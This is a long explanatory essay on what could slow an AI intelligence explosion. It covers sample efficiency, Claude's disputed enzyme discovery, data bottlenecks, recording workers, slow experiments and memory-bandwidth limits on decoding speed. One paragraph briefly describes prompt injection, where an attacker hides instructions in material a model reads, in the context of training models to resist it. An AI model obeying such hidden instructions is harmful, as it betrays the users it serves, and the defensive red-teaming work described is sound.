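Part of the difference may also come from how much storage each learner has relative to what it learns, rather than from evolution's prior. Zheng and Meister estimate that the genome and a century of learning at 10 bits per second would together supply less than 5 gigabytes, about a ten-thousandth of what the brain's connections could store. A language model has to squeeze trillions of tokens into far fewer parameters, which may force it to learn differently.

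### Gains since 2025

It is hard to say whether AI systems have become more sample-efficient since 2025. The clearest measurements come from comparing individual methods. For example, Hübotter and colleagues got a fourfold gain by letting a small model learn from error messages, though only on programming problems.

Davidson says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language models trained from scratch has increased. Most estimates of progress track algorithmic efficiency, which can rise even if the learner needs as much data as before. It can also rise because the data improved, and Davidson suspects this explains a large fraction of the measured gains. Suppose a company discards the worse half of its training text and gets an equally good model. It has halved its data and computing without changing the learning algorithm.

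A cleaner test would be to train one model with an old method and another with a new one on the same fixed collection of text, using as much computing power as each can benefit from, and compare how well they predict text that neither has seen. Outsiders can run this test on small models but not on the strongest ones, because the companies mostly keep their training data and methods secret.

Models can also learn from their context window (the text they can take into account at one time) without changing their parameters. Davidson considers this "in-context learning" already much more sample-efficient and flexible than training from scratch, but less flexible than human learning and unable to continue for as long.

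Measurements of this are also poor, because it isn't obvious which data to count. If a model learns an invented card game from one page of rules, it has used either a few hundred tokens or many trillions, depending on whether pretraining counts. The same problem arises with a person, who brings decades of experience to the game. Researchers could try tasks unlike anything in the model's training, but it is hard to be sure a task is new to the model when the training text covers much of the internet. A longer context window also lets a model take in more examples without making it better at learning from each one.

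Davidson expects AI eventually to match or exceed human sample efficiency. Models might get there by building up a memory of internal "thoughts" instead of a list of words, or by turning a little real data into a lot of practice material. This is a forecast about what much better AI researchers would invent, so current measurements can do little to confirm it.

### Old DNA data

A learner can also make progress by examining data that people have collected but never studied properly. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) describes such a search. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool, as an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA, and Anthropic wanted to know whether its agents could notice similar oddities.

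Biologists now have far more DNA data than they can read. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that DNA databases double in size every four years. Ordinary software can search them, but it sorts what it finds by features chosen in advance, so it misses anomalies outside those features. Experts can spot such anomalies, but there aren't enough experts to look at everything.

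Yoon and colleagues had Claude study reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in a collection of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), the agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these down to 20. One was a family of enzymes from unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. Next to the enzyme's gene was a series of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. Session records show that Claude noticed the repeats by reading the DNA directly.

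Biologists soon disputed how much of a discovery this was. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting, cites one biologist's widely shared complaint that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. The harder part is working out what the cluster does. Bassi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that Anthropic's own experts didn't know what this one does.

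Who found the pattern first is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already discovered it. The Irish Times reported in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations, and Anthropic denies that it did.

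If the conversations did influence the search, the case is much weaker evidence of what Claude can find alone. Either way, the agents took less than a day to find a pattern that interested specialists, using only DNA sequences that biologists had already collected in a database. Mestre's claim, if correct, means only that one other team had found the pattern first and not published it. Finding out what the enzyme system does will probably take laboratory experiments, and Anthropic has opened a laboratory where human scientists test what its agents report.

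## Data that must come from people and the physical world

People, like laboratory experiments, are a source of information that computing cannot replace. A good negotiator knows things that nobody has written down, and a company often has to offer a product to customers to find out whether they want it. An AI that improved itself inside a data centre would lack this information unless somebody recorded it or let the AI collect it. Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks this lack would slow but not stop a software intelligence explosion. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, thinks it would hold back superintelligence in most fields until AI had worked in the economy for years.

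### Three ways to run short of data

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Forethought, 2026) distinguishes between problems of data quantity, quality and coverage. A developer short of quantity needs more of what it already has, such as more programming tasks of the same difficulty. If the problem is quality, the examples teach the right skills but don't show them done well enough. Poor coverage means a skill is missing altogether. For example, a training set might include thousands of finished financial models in Excel but nothing that shows how an analyst builds one.

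Davidson is least worried about the quantity of data. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion extend a trend of getting the same capability from less computing power and data, so they don't depend on a growing supply of data. Researchers can also try many new methods on the same text.

Davidson is less confident about the period before an explosion, when AI still has to match human researchers. AI has plenty of code to learn from but few examples of good judgement about which experiments to run. If RL keeps teaching fairly narrow skills, a company may have to build practice tasks for most parts of AI research, or record its researchers' screens. He thinks this could cause a significant delay.

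After that point, AI companies have an unusual advantage because the job they want the AI to learn is done in their own offices. They can see where the AI fails and write demonstrations and tests for those failures. Reed makes a similar exception for programming, saying Anthropic clearly benefits from being its own customer.

### Better than the best human work

AI companies now pay a lot for good examples. OpenAI reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at about $150 an hour, to build financial models as training data. A startup called Mechanize turns real software into RL environments, simulated settings where a model can practise a task and get a score. In both cases the company extracts a skill that already exists in somebody's head or in a finished program. Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data anyone can easily get this way.

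Data above the ceiling has to be constructed from scratch, which is harder. One method is to let a model think about a problem for much longer than usual, then train its successor to reach the same answer quickly. If the first model needs an hour to find a good answer, the new one might need only a minute, and can then use the full hour on a more difficult problem. This takes computing power that the company could have used for other research. Another method is to set tasks that nobody can do yet but whose results are easy to check. Human experts already write some tasks like this, so it is possible to get past the ceiling.

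Davidson admits that the ceiling is a vague idea, and he gives a reason to think it may not matter much. In many areas the data have been getting close to the ceiling for some time, and progress there plausibly hasn't slowed. This is somewhat reassuring, but those areas probably include programming and mathematics, where machines can check the answers, so they may be a poor guide to work that only an expert can judge.

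### New techniques without textbooks

The other problem is what Davidson calls the paradigm tax. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI invents something to replace the transformer, no such writing will exist. Discovering a technique is also easier than understanding it deeply. Physicists understand general relativity far better now than Einstein did in 1917. So an AI that had caught up with human researchers on the old techniques might fall behind them again on those it had invented.

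The AI could write up its discovery and add the paper to the next model's training data, but models need so many more examples than people do that a few papers wouldn't be enough. It would have to produce a large and varied collection of explanations, code and worked problems, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human writing. A company could avoid this work by sticking to familiar methods, but it would miss some of the best new ones. Models should need fewer examples as learning algorithms improve. AI may eventually be better than people at taking up new techniques, since thousands of copies can practise one at the same time and together gain years of experience within a month of its invention.

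One reader of the essay raised the more basic difficulty that an explosion might be unable to start until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field, which means learning from a few recent results. In Davidson's account, AI matches human researchers before then by making up for inefficient learning with speed, numbers and broad knowledge. This requires a great many AI researchers that learn inefficiently to do as well as a few good ones, and it is hard to say in advance whether they would.

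Davidson would be surprised if the ceiling and the tax together made the explosion take more than twice as long, though this is a judgement rather than a calculation. He also expects them to lengthen every stage by a similar proportion, in which case progress could still accelerate. A doubling would turn a five-month explosion into a ten-month one, which would still give governments little time to respond.

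### Skills that nobody wrote down

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, is willing to suppose that AI will automate AI research, but he disputes that superintelligence at everything else would quickly follow. AI systems seem to get good at whatever they can practise, and he thinks AI companies lack the data for them to practise most things. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, gave models an enormous record of programming work. But there is "no Github for closing a Series B" (a round of startup funding) or for negotiating with a militia.

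For most jobs the training text contains descriptions, commentary and advice. Reed compares learning from it to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. His test is Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online, which Claude writes about well but doesn't play very well. To suggest how much data is missing in other fields, Reed guesses that teaching models to program would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour if the internet had never existed.

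The philosopher Michael Polanyi called knowledge that people reveal only through practice "tacit", and the blog Wyclif's Dust applies his idea to AI. A model can read about plumbing as easily as about actuarial science, but learning to be a plumber is very different from learning to be an actuary.

Reed doesn't think better sample efficiency would help, because a learner that needs a thousandth as much data still learns nothing if none is available. But some useful data does seem to be available. Someone who has read a lot about negotiation and then watches ten negotiations is better off than someone who has only watched the ten. An efficient learner might learn quite a lot from the existing commentary and a few real examples.

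Current training methods need a lot of data from human experts. RL works only if a model sometimes succeeds, so companies first need step-by-step records of experts doing the work. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, describes "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories". He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples, scoring guides and explanations of their reasoning. Data companies even advertise for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files. Companies can afford this because they can train a model once and use it in billions of sessions. But Patel is describing the algorithms that Davidson expects AI researchers to replace. Patel leaves open whether AIs that learn so inefficiently could find the replacement.

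Money does not always solve the shortage of experts either. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds RL environments for several leading AI companies. One of its projects trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The work requires red-teamers, people skilled at attacking AI systems. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, McIntyre told the news site Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He also warned that companies that go too fast will "just produce slop". He has a commercial reason to stress how hard the environments are to make, because he sells them, but he also knows the work first-hand. The shortage would ease if AI became better at red-teaming than the people he hires.

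### What customers have not yet chosen

Some of the missing information doesn't exist anywhere yet. Whether people will buy a new product depends on choices they haven't made, and Reed argues that even a perfect simulator could not generate the answer in advance. He traces this idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that markets bring together knowledge scattered among millions of people. Reed gives an example from the board game Twilight Imperium, in which he spends weeks planning a strategy that the other players make useless within five minutes of play.

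An AI that practised business in a simulation could therefore get better at the simulation without getting better at business. This is the "Goodhart Singularity" in Reed's title, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when people target it. Programming already has a mild version of this problem. On SWE-bench, a test of programming ability, human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept.

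Reed makes a good case that an AI would need contact with real people, but that contact need not be slow. A popular website can show two designs to thousands of visitors and learn by evening which one they prefer, while American presidential elections provide one result every four years. An AI could become very good at tasks like designing websites long before it had much evidence about tasks like winning elections.

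### Recording people at work

Davidson proposes that AI learn unwritten skills from recordings of people at work. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, an AI would get about 300 years of experience in that occupation. For a role that only one person fills, the AI would have to follow that person like an apprentice, which would take longer.

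With a forty-hour week, this comes to roughly 700,000 hours of recordings for each occupation. That is not much data for today's algorithms. According to Patel, developers have collected millions of hours of robot demonstrations, but robots still can't do complex, open-ended work. So the proposal depends on first developing a much better learning algorithm, as Davidson intends.

The 300 years would also be made up of a thousand four-month stretches, so none would cover a full tax year or show how a decision turned out two years later. The forum post *Some thoughts pointing to slower AI take-off* makes this point about prediction in general. To predict the effects of its actions a year ahead, an AI needs cases that somebody has followed for a year, and dealings with people happen in real time. Old emails, accounts and project files could fill some of the gaps.

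Companies have started making recordings like these, though on a smaller scale. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons at a textile factory in Karur, India, while wearing a camera that records her hand movements. It was the third time the factory had told her to wear one, and she learned from the reporter that the video would help train robots to take over her job. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes Memories.ai, a startup that uses gig workers to film physical tasks. The startup says its customers include three leading AI laboratories.

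Office workers have been more able to object. In April 2026 Meta announced that it would log its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI agents, and more than 1,500 people signed a petition against the plan. The company then let staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Later in June it decided to pause the programme while it looked into security concerns (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*). Davidson's plan could be harder to carry out, because it requires recordings from every occupation rather than from one company's own staff.

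Reed doubts that the recordings would work quickly even with full cooperation. He told Transformer that if everybody at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wore a camera, narrated their work and answered the AI's questions, he would still expect it to take months to collect enough data to begin, and the first attempt to fail. Researchers would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He thinks delays like these could lengthen a takeoff by several years. McIntyre agrees that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current methods.

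Many companies will not want to hand over their data, because their private knowledge keeps competitors away. Davidson thinks AI companies could pay more for it than it earns its owners, or agree to train an AI that works only for the company that supplied the data. He also gives an example in which bargaining breaks down. Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each make $1 a year. If all three sell their know-how to an AI company, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company has the missing know-how and takes $4 of that, leaving the two sellers with $1 between them instead of the $2 they used to make. If all three sell and share the $9 equally, each gets $3, which is less than the $4 it would get as the only one to refuse.

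Davidson isn't sure how realistic the example is. Overall, he guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, because once one company uses it, the others soon have to use it too. Hospitals, courts and government offices face much less competitive pressure.

### Whether a learning algorithm transfers

Davidson's whole account of the wider economy depends on AI researchers finding an efficient learning algorithm with digital tasks, and on that algorithm also working for physical tasks. People often object that neural networks do badly outside the field they trained in. He replies that they are confusing a trained network with the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm learned both games. Researchers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot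 control.

This is good evidence that an algorithm can work in a new field, but weaker evidence that it will learn the field from little data, as the plan requires. AlphaZero had to practise each game separately on a huge scale, with a perfect simulator of the rules. Transformers can control robots, but they need many demonstrations.

Davidson also relies on the example of humans, who can learn subjects that evolution never prepared them for. But evolution shaped human learning in the physical world, and people later applied it to symbols and screens. An algorithm developed in a data centre would have to go from symbols to the physical world, and we can infer little from humans about how easy that is.

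AI companies can measure whether a learning algorithm transfers to new tasks while they develop it, which evolution could not do. Davidson suggests developing an algorithm on programming and mathematics, then checking whether it also learns World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and convoluted government IT systems. Developers would keep the algorithms that transferred and try them on a few real-world tasks. Reed doubts that automated researchers could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without testing both on a varied set of real problems.

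His objection is strong against a sealed data centre but much weaker against a company with customers, robots and a laboratory, since testing an algorithm takes far less real-world data than training a model for every occupation. Patel mentions that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. If an algorithm developed entirely on digital tasks could learn to control a new arm from a similar amount of experience, Davidson's case would be much stronger. If many attempts failed, even with algorithms that learned new software easily, that would favour Reed.

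### Self-driving cars

Sceptics often cite self-driving cars as an example of how slowly AI can learn in the physical world. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the cars' development with AlphaZero's self-play. As the cars improved, they could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which engineers used to improve them again. Safety limited how much larger each round could be than the one before, so this loop took more than two decades, while AlphaZero's took hours.

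A more efficient learner would need fewer rounds. Teenagers learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, far less than the cars needed. But a developer also has to show that the car is safe. If human drivers have one fatal crash for every 100 million miles, the new cars would have to cover about 300 million miles in total without a fatal crash before a tester could be 95% confident that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 270 miles a day, could do this in under four months, but cities would have to allow cars of unknown safety on their streets. Good simulations and records of near misses might reduce the mileage, though someone would have to check them against real crashes.

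Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Since organisations leave much of what they know unwritten, AI may have to go through the process separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation. New knowledge about people and societies will often require experiments on them, from drug tests to economic policies. They think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers scale up such experiments rapidly. Little of this applies to AI research itself, where a failed experiment usually wastes only money and computing time.

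### Slow experiments and scarce scientists

In 2011, Anders Sandberg listed experiments third among possible limits. Loosemore and Goertzel replied that scientists seemed to be the scarcer resource, because companies complained that researchers were expensive and hard to find, not that physical processes were too slow. They argued that it would be a strange coincidence if laboratories had run short of scientists and had also independently reached the maximum speed of experiments. With twice as many scientists, some would surely invent faster methods. For example, a clever set of tiny experiments might give the same information as waiting for a silicon crystal to grow.

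This is a fair reason to expect some experiments could go faster. It doesn't show how much faster, and Loosemore and Goertzel say nobody has a solid basis for guessing the limits. A laboratory can also be both short of scientists and held up by slow experiments. By Amdahl's law, if half of a project's time is spent waiting, even infinitely fast thinking will only halve the total. Loosemore and Goertzel suggest that AI might deliver a thousand years of science in one year, but only if experiments don't slow it down.

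Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, takes a position between these. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he estimates that many more talented researchers could increase major biological discoveries tenfold or more. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes, even though the data were already available. He guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because processes in cells and animals take time and researchers have to repeat some experiments whose results nobody could have deduced.

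Complaints that nature is slow are most common in research on ageing. ARPA-H, an American government agency that funds health research, attributes the lack of drugs that extend healthy life to how long ageing takes. A trial that waited for participants to become ill or disabled would take too long. A planned trial of metformin, an old diabetes drug that may delay several diseases of old age, would follow more than 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years. Funding also causes delay. According to AFAR's *The TAME Trial*, the study's design is ready, but its organisers are still trying to raise the money to launch it.

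Researchers in an ARPA-H programme called PROSPR are searching old long-term studies for biomarkers, such as substances in the blood, that change early and predict health many years later. A trial could then measure these biomarkers after one to three years instead of waiting decades for health outcomes. Belsky Lab's *Finding Aging Biomarkers by Searching Existing Trials (FAST)* describes a project in this programme that draws on six earlier trials, one of which tested metformin for preventing diabetes.

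This is close to what Loosemore and Goertzel predicted, since clever scientists are replacing a slow experiment with a faster one. It works only because other people have already waited decades for results and kept the records. A drug might also improve a biomarker without helping anyone live longer, which is why Amodei wants biomarkers that resist Goodhart's law. For a drug unlike any in the old studies, somebody would still have to follow patients for a long time to be sure it worked.

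### Waiting time and bandwidth

A long wait is different from low information bandwidth. If the metformin trial reported only whether the drug worked, it would supply at most one bit about that question in six years. If its researchers also measured 100 proteins in each participant's blood every year, they would still wait six years but would end up with about 1.8 million measurements.

As with month-long RL projects, running more trials in parallel increases the bandwidth without shortening the wait. This is enough if the researchers can plan every trial in advance. In twenty questions, for example, a player can number the million or so objects in binary and write down all twenty questions before the game, each about one digit. Twenty friends could then ask them at the same time.

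The wait matters more when one experiment has to finish before anybody can design the next. A chemist may need to see how a drug fails before knowing which molecule to make instead. Ten rounds would take sixty years with six-year trials, or ten to thirty years with the biomarkers that PROSPR is looking for. A larger budget wouldn't shorten either wait, but an AI that could predict more failures might need only three rounds. Amodei thinks many, perhaps most, major discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

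Better treatments can also shorten trials. The number of patients researchers need to distinguish a drug's effect from chance falls with the square of the effect's size, so a drug with ten times the effect needs about a hundredth as many patients. Amodei notes that the average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, while the very effective mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 won approval in nine months. He thinks two months would have been enough.

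Improving AI software usually doesn't require waiting for cells or patients. The experiments are mostly training runs and tests of finished models, which take from seconds to months depending on the size of the model and the speed of the machines.

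## Memory bandwidth and how fast a model can run

An AI that does research spends much of its time generating text, such as reasoning, code and commands. How fast it generates text usually depends more on how fast the chip can read data from memory than on how fast the chip can do arithmetic.

### How a model generates a token

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* divides the work of answering a request into two stages. During prefill, the model processes all the tokens in the prompt together and stores intermediate results for each one. During decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time.

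To generate a token, the chip reads the model's parameters, or weights, from memory, layer by layer. It multiplies each weight by a number computed from the text so far and adds the product to a running total. It also reads the stored results for all the earlier tokens, because the new token depends on them. The chip has far too little memory of its own to hold all this, so it reads everything again for the next token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token. The chip then reads only those weights, but they can still take up many gigabytes.

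Prefill reads the same weights but uses each one for thousands of tokens. Engineers describe the difference in terms of arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves. The roofline formula then gives the highest speed the program can reach:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Suppose a model has 100 gigabytes of active weights and stores each weight in one byte. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, so the intensity is 2 FLOP per byte. NVIDIA's H100, for years the standard AI chip, has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, which allows 6.7 trillion operations per second. That is about a third of one per cent of its peak. Since each token takes 200 billion operations, one user gets about 33 tokens per second. Dividing the bandwidth by the 100 gigabytes gives the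 same answer. (An H100 holds only 80 gigabytes, so in practice the model would need two of them, which could together read it twice as fast.)

NVIDIA's current chip, Rubin, has 288 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 19.2 terabytes per second, so it could generate 192 tokens per second from the same model. Rubin can perform 35,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. A 4-bit weight takes half a byte, so the intensity is 4 operations per byte, and the formula gives a limit of 77 trillion operations per second, about 0.2% of the peak. A program would need to perform about 1,800 operations per byte to keep all of Rubin's arithmetic units busy.

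### Many users at once

Operators raise the intensity by batching, or generating tokens for many users at once. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for everyone in the batch. If weights were the only data, about 450 users would be enough to reach Rubin's peak. But each user also has their own stored context, which the chip has to read separately.

Epoch AI analyzes the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack reads all of them at each step because a large batch is likely to need every expert. The stored context for a conversation of about 8,500 tokens adds 278 megabytes per user. The rack can in theory read 576 terabytes per second. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs and estimated that such systems achieve about 30% of their theoretical bandwidth and lose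 about 5 milliseconds per token to fixed delays, such as communication between chips.

These figures give the approximate speeds below, which exclude the time spent processing prompts. The long-context columns assume that the size of the stored context is proportional to its length.

| Users | Tokens per second each, 8,500-token context | Total | Tokens per second each, 128,500-token context | Total |
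|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 127 | 126 | 126 |
| 100 | 124 | 12,400 | 97 | 9,700 |
| 800 | 109 | 87,000 | 37 | 29,000 |

With short contexts, batching 800 users together instead of serving one multiplies total output by nearly 700 and slows each user's output by only about 14%. Batching never makes any user's answer arrive sooner, and it helps much less with long contexts, which are typical of AI agents. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that tests AI hardware, long conversations also fill the fast memory, so operators have to move some of the stored context to slower memory or disks.

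Adding users raises total tokens per second only until arithmetic becomes the limit. Epoch AI estimates that this happens at about 870 users for prompts of 8,000 tokens and 130 for prompts of 25,000. A single user with a whole rack gains little from faster memory because the fixed delay takes up more than half of the time per token. Even infinite bandwidth would give that user only 200 tokens per second.

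### Clock speed and thinking speed

A system's throughput is the total number of tokens it produces per second, and its serial speed is how fast it can extend one chain of reasoning. People who say that AI thinks millions of times faster than a person often base this on clock speed rather than on throughput or serial speed. A chip's clock ticks about a billion times per second, while neurons typically fire between 1 and 100 times per second.

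Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, argues in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that a clock tick is far too short for any useful step of a model's work. On the A100, an older NVIDIA chip, fetching a number from the larger of the two on-chip caches takes 200 to 350 ticks. Multiplying two matrices, the basic operation in a language model, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or about 100 microseconds if the chip is to run efficiently. A model with 100 layers might need 200 of these multiplications in a row. At 100 microseconds each, they would take 20 milliseconds per token, which is 50 tokens per second.

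The same model could run faster than 50 tokens per second. At 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, it could produce about 1,100 tokens per second, though most of the chip's arithmetic units would be idle. NVIDIA reports that a rack of its GB300 chips can already serve Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, at up to about 215 tokens per second per user. Erdil's main point still holds, because even 215 tokens per second is only one token for about every five million ticks of a one-gigahertz clock.

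One reply in the discussion of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* converts 50 tokens per second to about 20 words per second, compared with one word per second for a fast typist. By the same conversion, 215 tokens per second is about 86 times as fast as the typist. A computer multiplies 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times faster than a person. None of these ratios measures how fast an AI does research, since a model may need many more or fewer words than a person to reach the same conclusion.

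### What research needs

High throughput is enough when the work divides into separate pieces. Anthropic's 950 agents could search different parts of a DNA database without waiting for one another, and OpenAI's model could attempt thousands of mathematics problems independently. This capacity is growing. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips from two years of production could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees.

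Serial speed matters when each step depends on the last, as in a long proof or a search for a fault where the result of each test helps determine the next. A chain of reasoning ten million tokens long takes about 28 hours at 100 tokens per second. A thousand copies could follow a thousand different chains in that time, and one of them might find a shorter route, but they could not finish the original chain any sooner. Faster generation would shorten the reasoning in each cycle of self-improvement, but not a six-week training run, where the updates must also happen in order because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced.

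Reinforcement learning gets only a small number of bits from each rollout, and slow decoding also makes each rollout take more chip time. Epoch AI's figures imply that, at the rack's full theoretical speed, one user's 8,000-token prompt takes about a millisecond to process and a 1,000-token answer takes 868 milliseconds, so each generated token takes about 7,000 times as long as a prompt token. Batching 870 users together lowers the ratio to about 12. Batching makes large-scale RL practical, but a model still needs far more chip time to write its own practice material than to read the same amount of existing text.

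Slow decoding also delays training. At 100 tokens per second, a million-token attempt takes nearly three hours, not counting time spent waiting for programs the model has started. The next update has to wait for the slowest attempts. Developers can avoid this wait by training on attempts from a slightly older version of the model, but this can make RL unstable.

### Links between chips

Dividing each layer among many chips can raise serial speed, because the chips all read their share of the weights at once. The 72 Rubin chips in a rack could together read 100 gigabytes in 0.07 milliseconds, fast enough in theory for 14,000 tokens per second.

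But the chips have to exchange results before they can start the next layer. NVIDIA lists 3 terabytes per second for each Rubin chip's links within the rack, about a sixth of its memory bandwidth, and 0.45 terabytes per second for its connection to the wider network, about a fortieth. For one user the exchanges carry little data, so the delay in starting each one matters more than the bandwidth. If a model has 60 layers with two exchanges each, and every exchange takes 10 microseconds, the exchanges add 1.2 milliseconds per token, about 17 times as long as reading from memory takes.

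Distance adds almost no delay inside a rack, since a signal in optical fibre travels about 200 metres in a microsecond. Between data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, a signal takes 5 milliseconds each way. If the same model had to make its 120 exchanges over that distance, each token would take at least 0.6 seconds. Separate copies of a model in the two data centres could still send each other messages without noticeable delay.

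More specialised hardware could run models much faster. In the discussion of Erdil's essay, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving every connection in a model its own multiplier, so that the hardware never has to fetch weights from memory. The engineer estimated that this could run a model one to two million times faster than the brain, but would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100 for a model the size of GPT-3.5. A reply pointed out that a chip with 10^15 multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, and light could cross it only about 300,000 times per second. The engineer would divide the circuits among thousands of chips with their own clocks, which keeps each chip fast, but signals still have to cross the whole machine for each token. The engineer also conceded that slower, shared hardware earns more from the same silicon and power, which is a good reason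 to expect companies not to build such a machine soon.

### Whether bandwidth prevents an explosion

In 2011, Loosemore and Goertzel examined whether bandwidth and light-speed delays would limit a rise from human-level intelligence to 100 to 1,000 times that level. They thought traffic between AIs would become a problem only if some AIs ran out of work while waiting for a free channel to the others. They considered this very unlikely because research on intelligence divides into so many separate questions.

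Simple arithmetic supports Loosemore and Goertzel on channel capacity. An agent that writes 200 tokens per second, at 17 bits per token, produces 3,400 bits per second. The output of a million such agents would take up a tiny fraction of one Rubin chip's network connection. Reading it all is much harder. If a thousand agents each tried to follow everything the others wrote, each would have to read about 200,000 tokens per second, enough to fill a million-token context window in five seconds. They would have to divide the work and exchange summaries, as people do, and how well that works depends largely on whether Loosemore and Goertzel are right that the research divides well.

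Loosemore and Goertzel were more concerned about traffic inside a single AI. If its working memory required a connection between every pair of items, doubling the items would roughly quadruple the connections. Language models have a version of this problem, because they relate each token to all the earlier ones. But Loosemore and Goertzel expected AI to become several orders of magnitude faster before internal bandwidth limited it. Neurons exchange signals about once per millisecond, and electronics can do so much more often. They suggested that replacing neurons with silicon and copper might give a thousandfold speedup before light-speed delays mattered. It would be a strange coincidence if the speed of light imposed a limit at about the same level as the brain's slow signals do.

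This argument is about a brain-like machine with faster parts. Current AI systems, however, store their weights apart from their arithmetic units, so moving data between the two already limits them at speeds well below a thousand times those of people.

Jacob Cannell argues for much tighter physical limits in *Brain Efficiency*. If the brain used a million times more energy than physics requires, an AI that had just matched it could still improve its hardware roughly a millionfold, and an intelligence explosion might make that happen quickly. But if the brain is already close to the limits, an AI will have used up most of the possible hardware gains by the time it matches the brain, and the takeoff will be slower.

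Cannell bases much of his case on the energy needed to move data. Sending a bit along an ordinary wire takes energy in proportion to the wire's length, at least about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre. To simulate one step of a brain-sized network, a GPU (the usual type of AI chip) would have to read about 10^15 bits from memory about 3 centimetres away:

10^15 bits × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre × 3 × 10^7 nanometres = 3,000 joules

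At 100 steps per second, this comes to 300 kilowatts, while the brain uses about 10 watts. The brain's synapses both store the weights and do the computing, so only the neurons' signals have to travel, and they amount to about 10,000 times less data. Cannell estimates that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the energy limit for its size, and that GPUs are within a factor of ten to a hundred of theirs.

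He also explains why the brain is slow. The power it needs rises in proportion to its speed, and he thinks a huge memory with a slow clock is more useful on a fixed energy budget than a small memory with a fast one. A GPU from 2021 had enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory. About a thousand GPUs would be needed to hold the network, and through batching they could run a thousand copies of it at once, which increases throughput but not serial speed.

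This answers part of the coincidence argument. If evolution gave up speed to save energy, it isn't surprising that the brain is both slow and close to a physical limit. But an AI company can use more than the brain's 10 watts. By Cannell's estimates, a brain-like machine running a thousand times faster would use about 10 kilowatts and produce heat about as densely as current GPUs, which engineers can already cool. These estimates therefore allow the speedup that Loosemore and Goertzel called an explosion, provided someone can build hardware that stores and computes in the same place on that scale. A millionfold speedup looks far less plausible, since it would take 10 megawatts and make the machine hotter than the surface of the sun.

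The limits also apply only to conventional electronics. Cannell acknowledges that light carries data over long distances far more efficiently than wires, but considers optical parts too bulky for most connections within a chip. The larger gap in his argument may be that he does not directly address software. An AI with a better algorithm might do the same work as the brain without matching its hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, fewer than 3% of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections.

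### Memory and arithmetic since 2025

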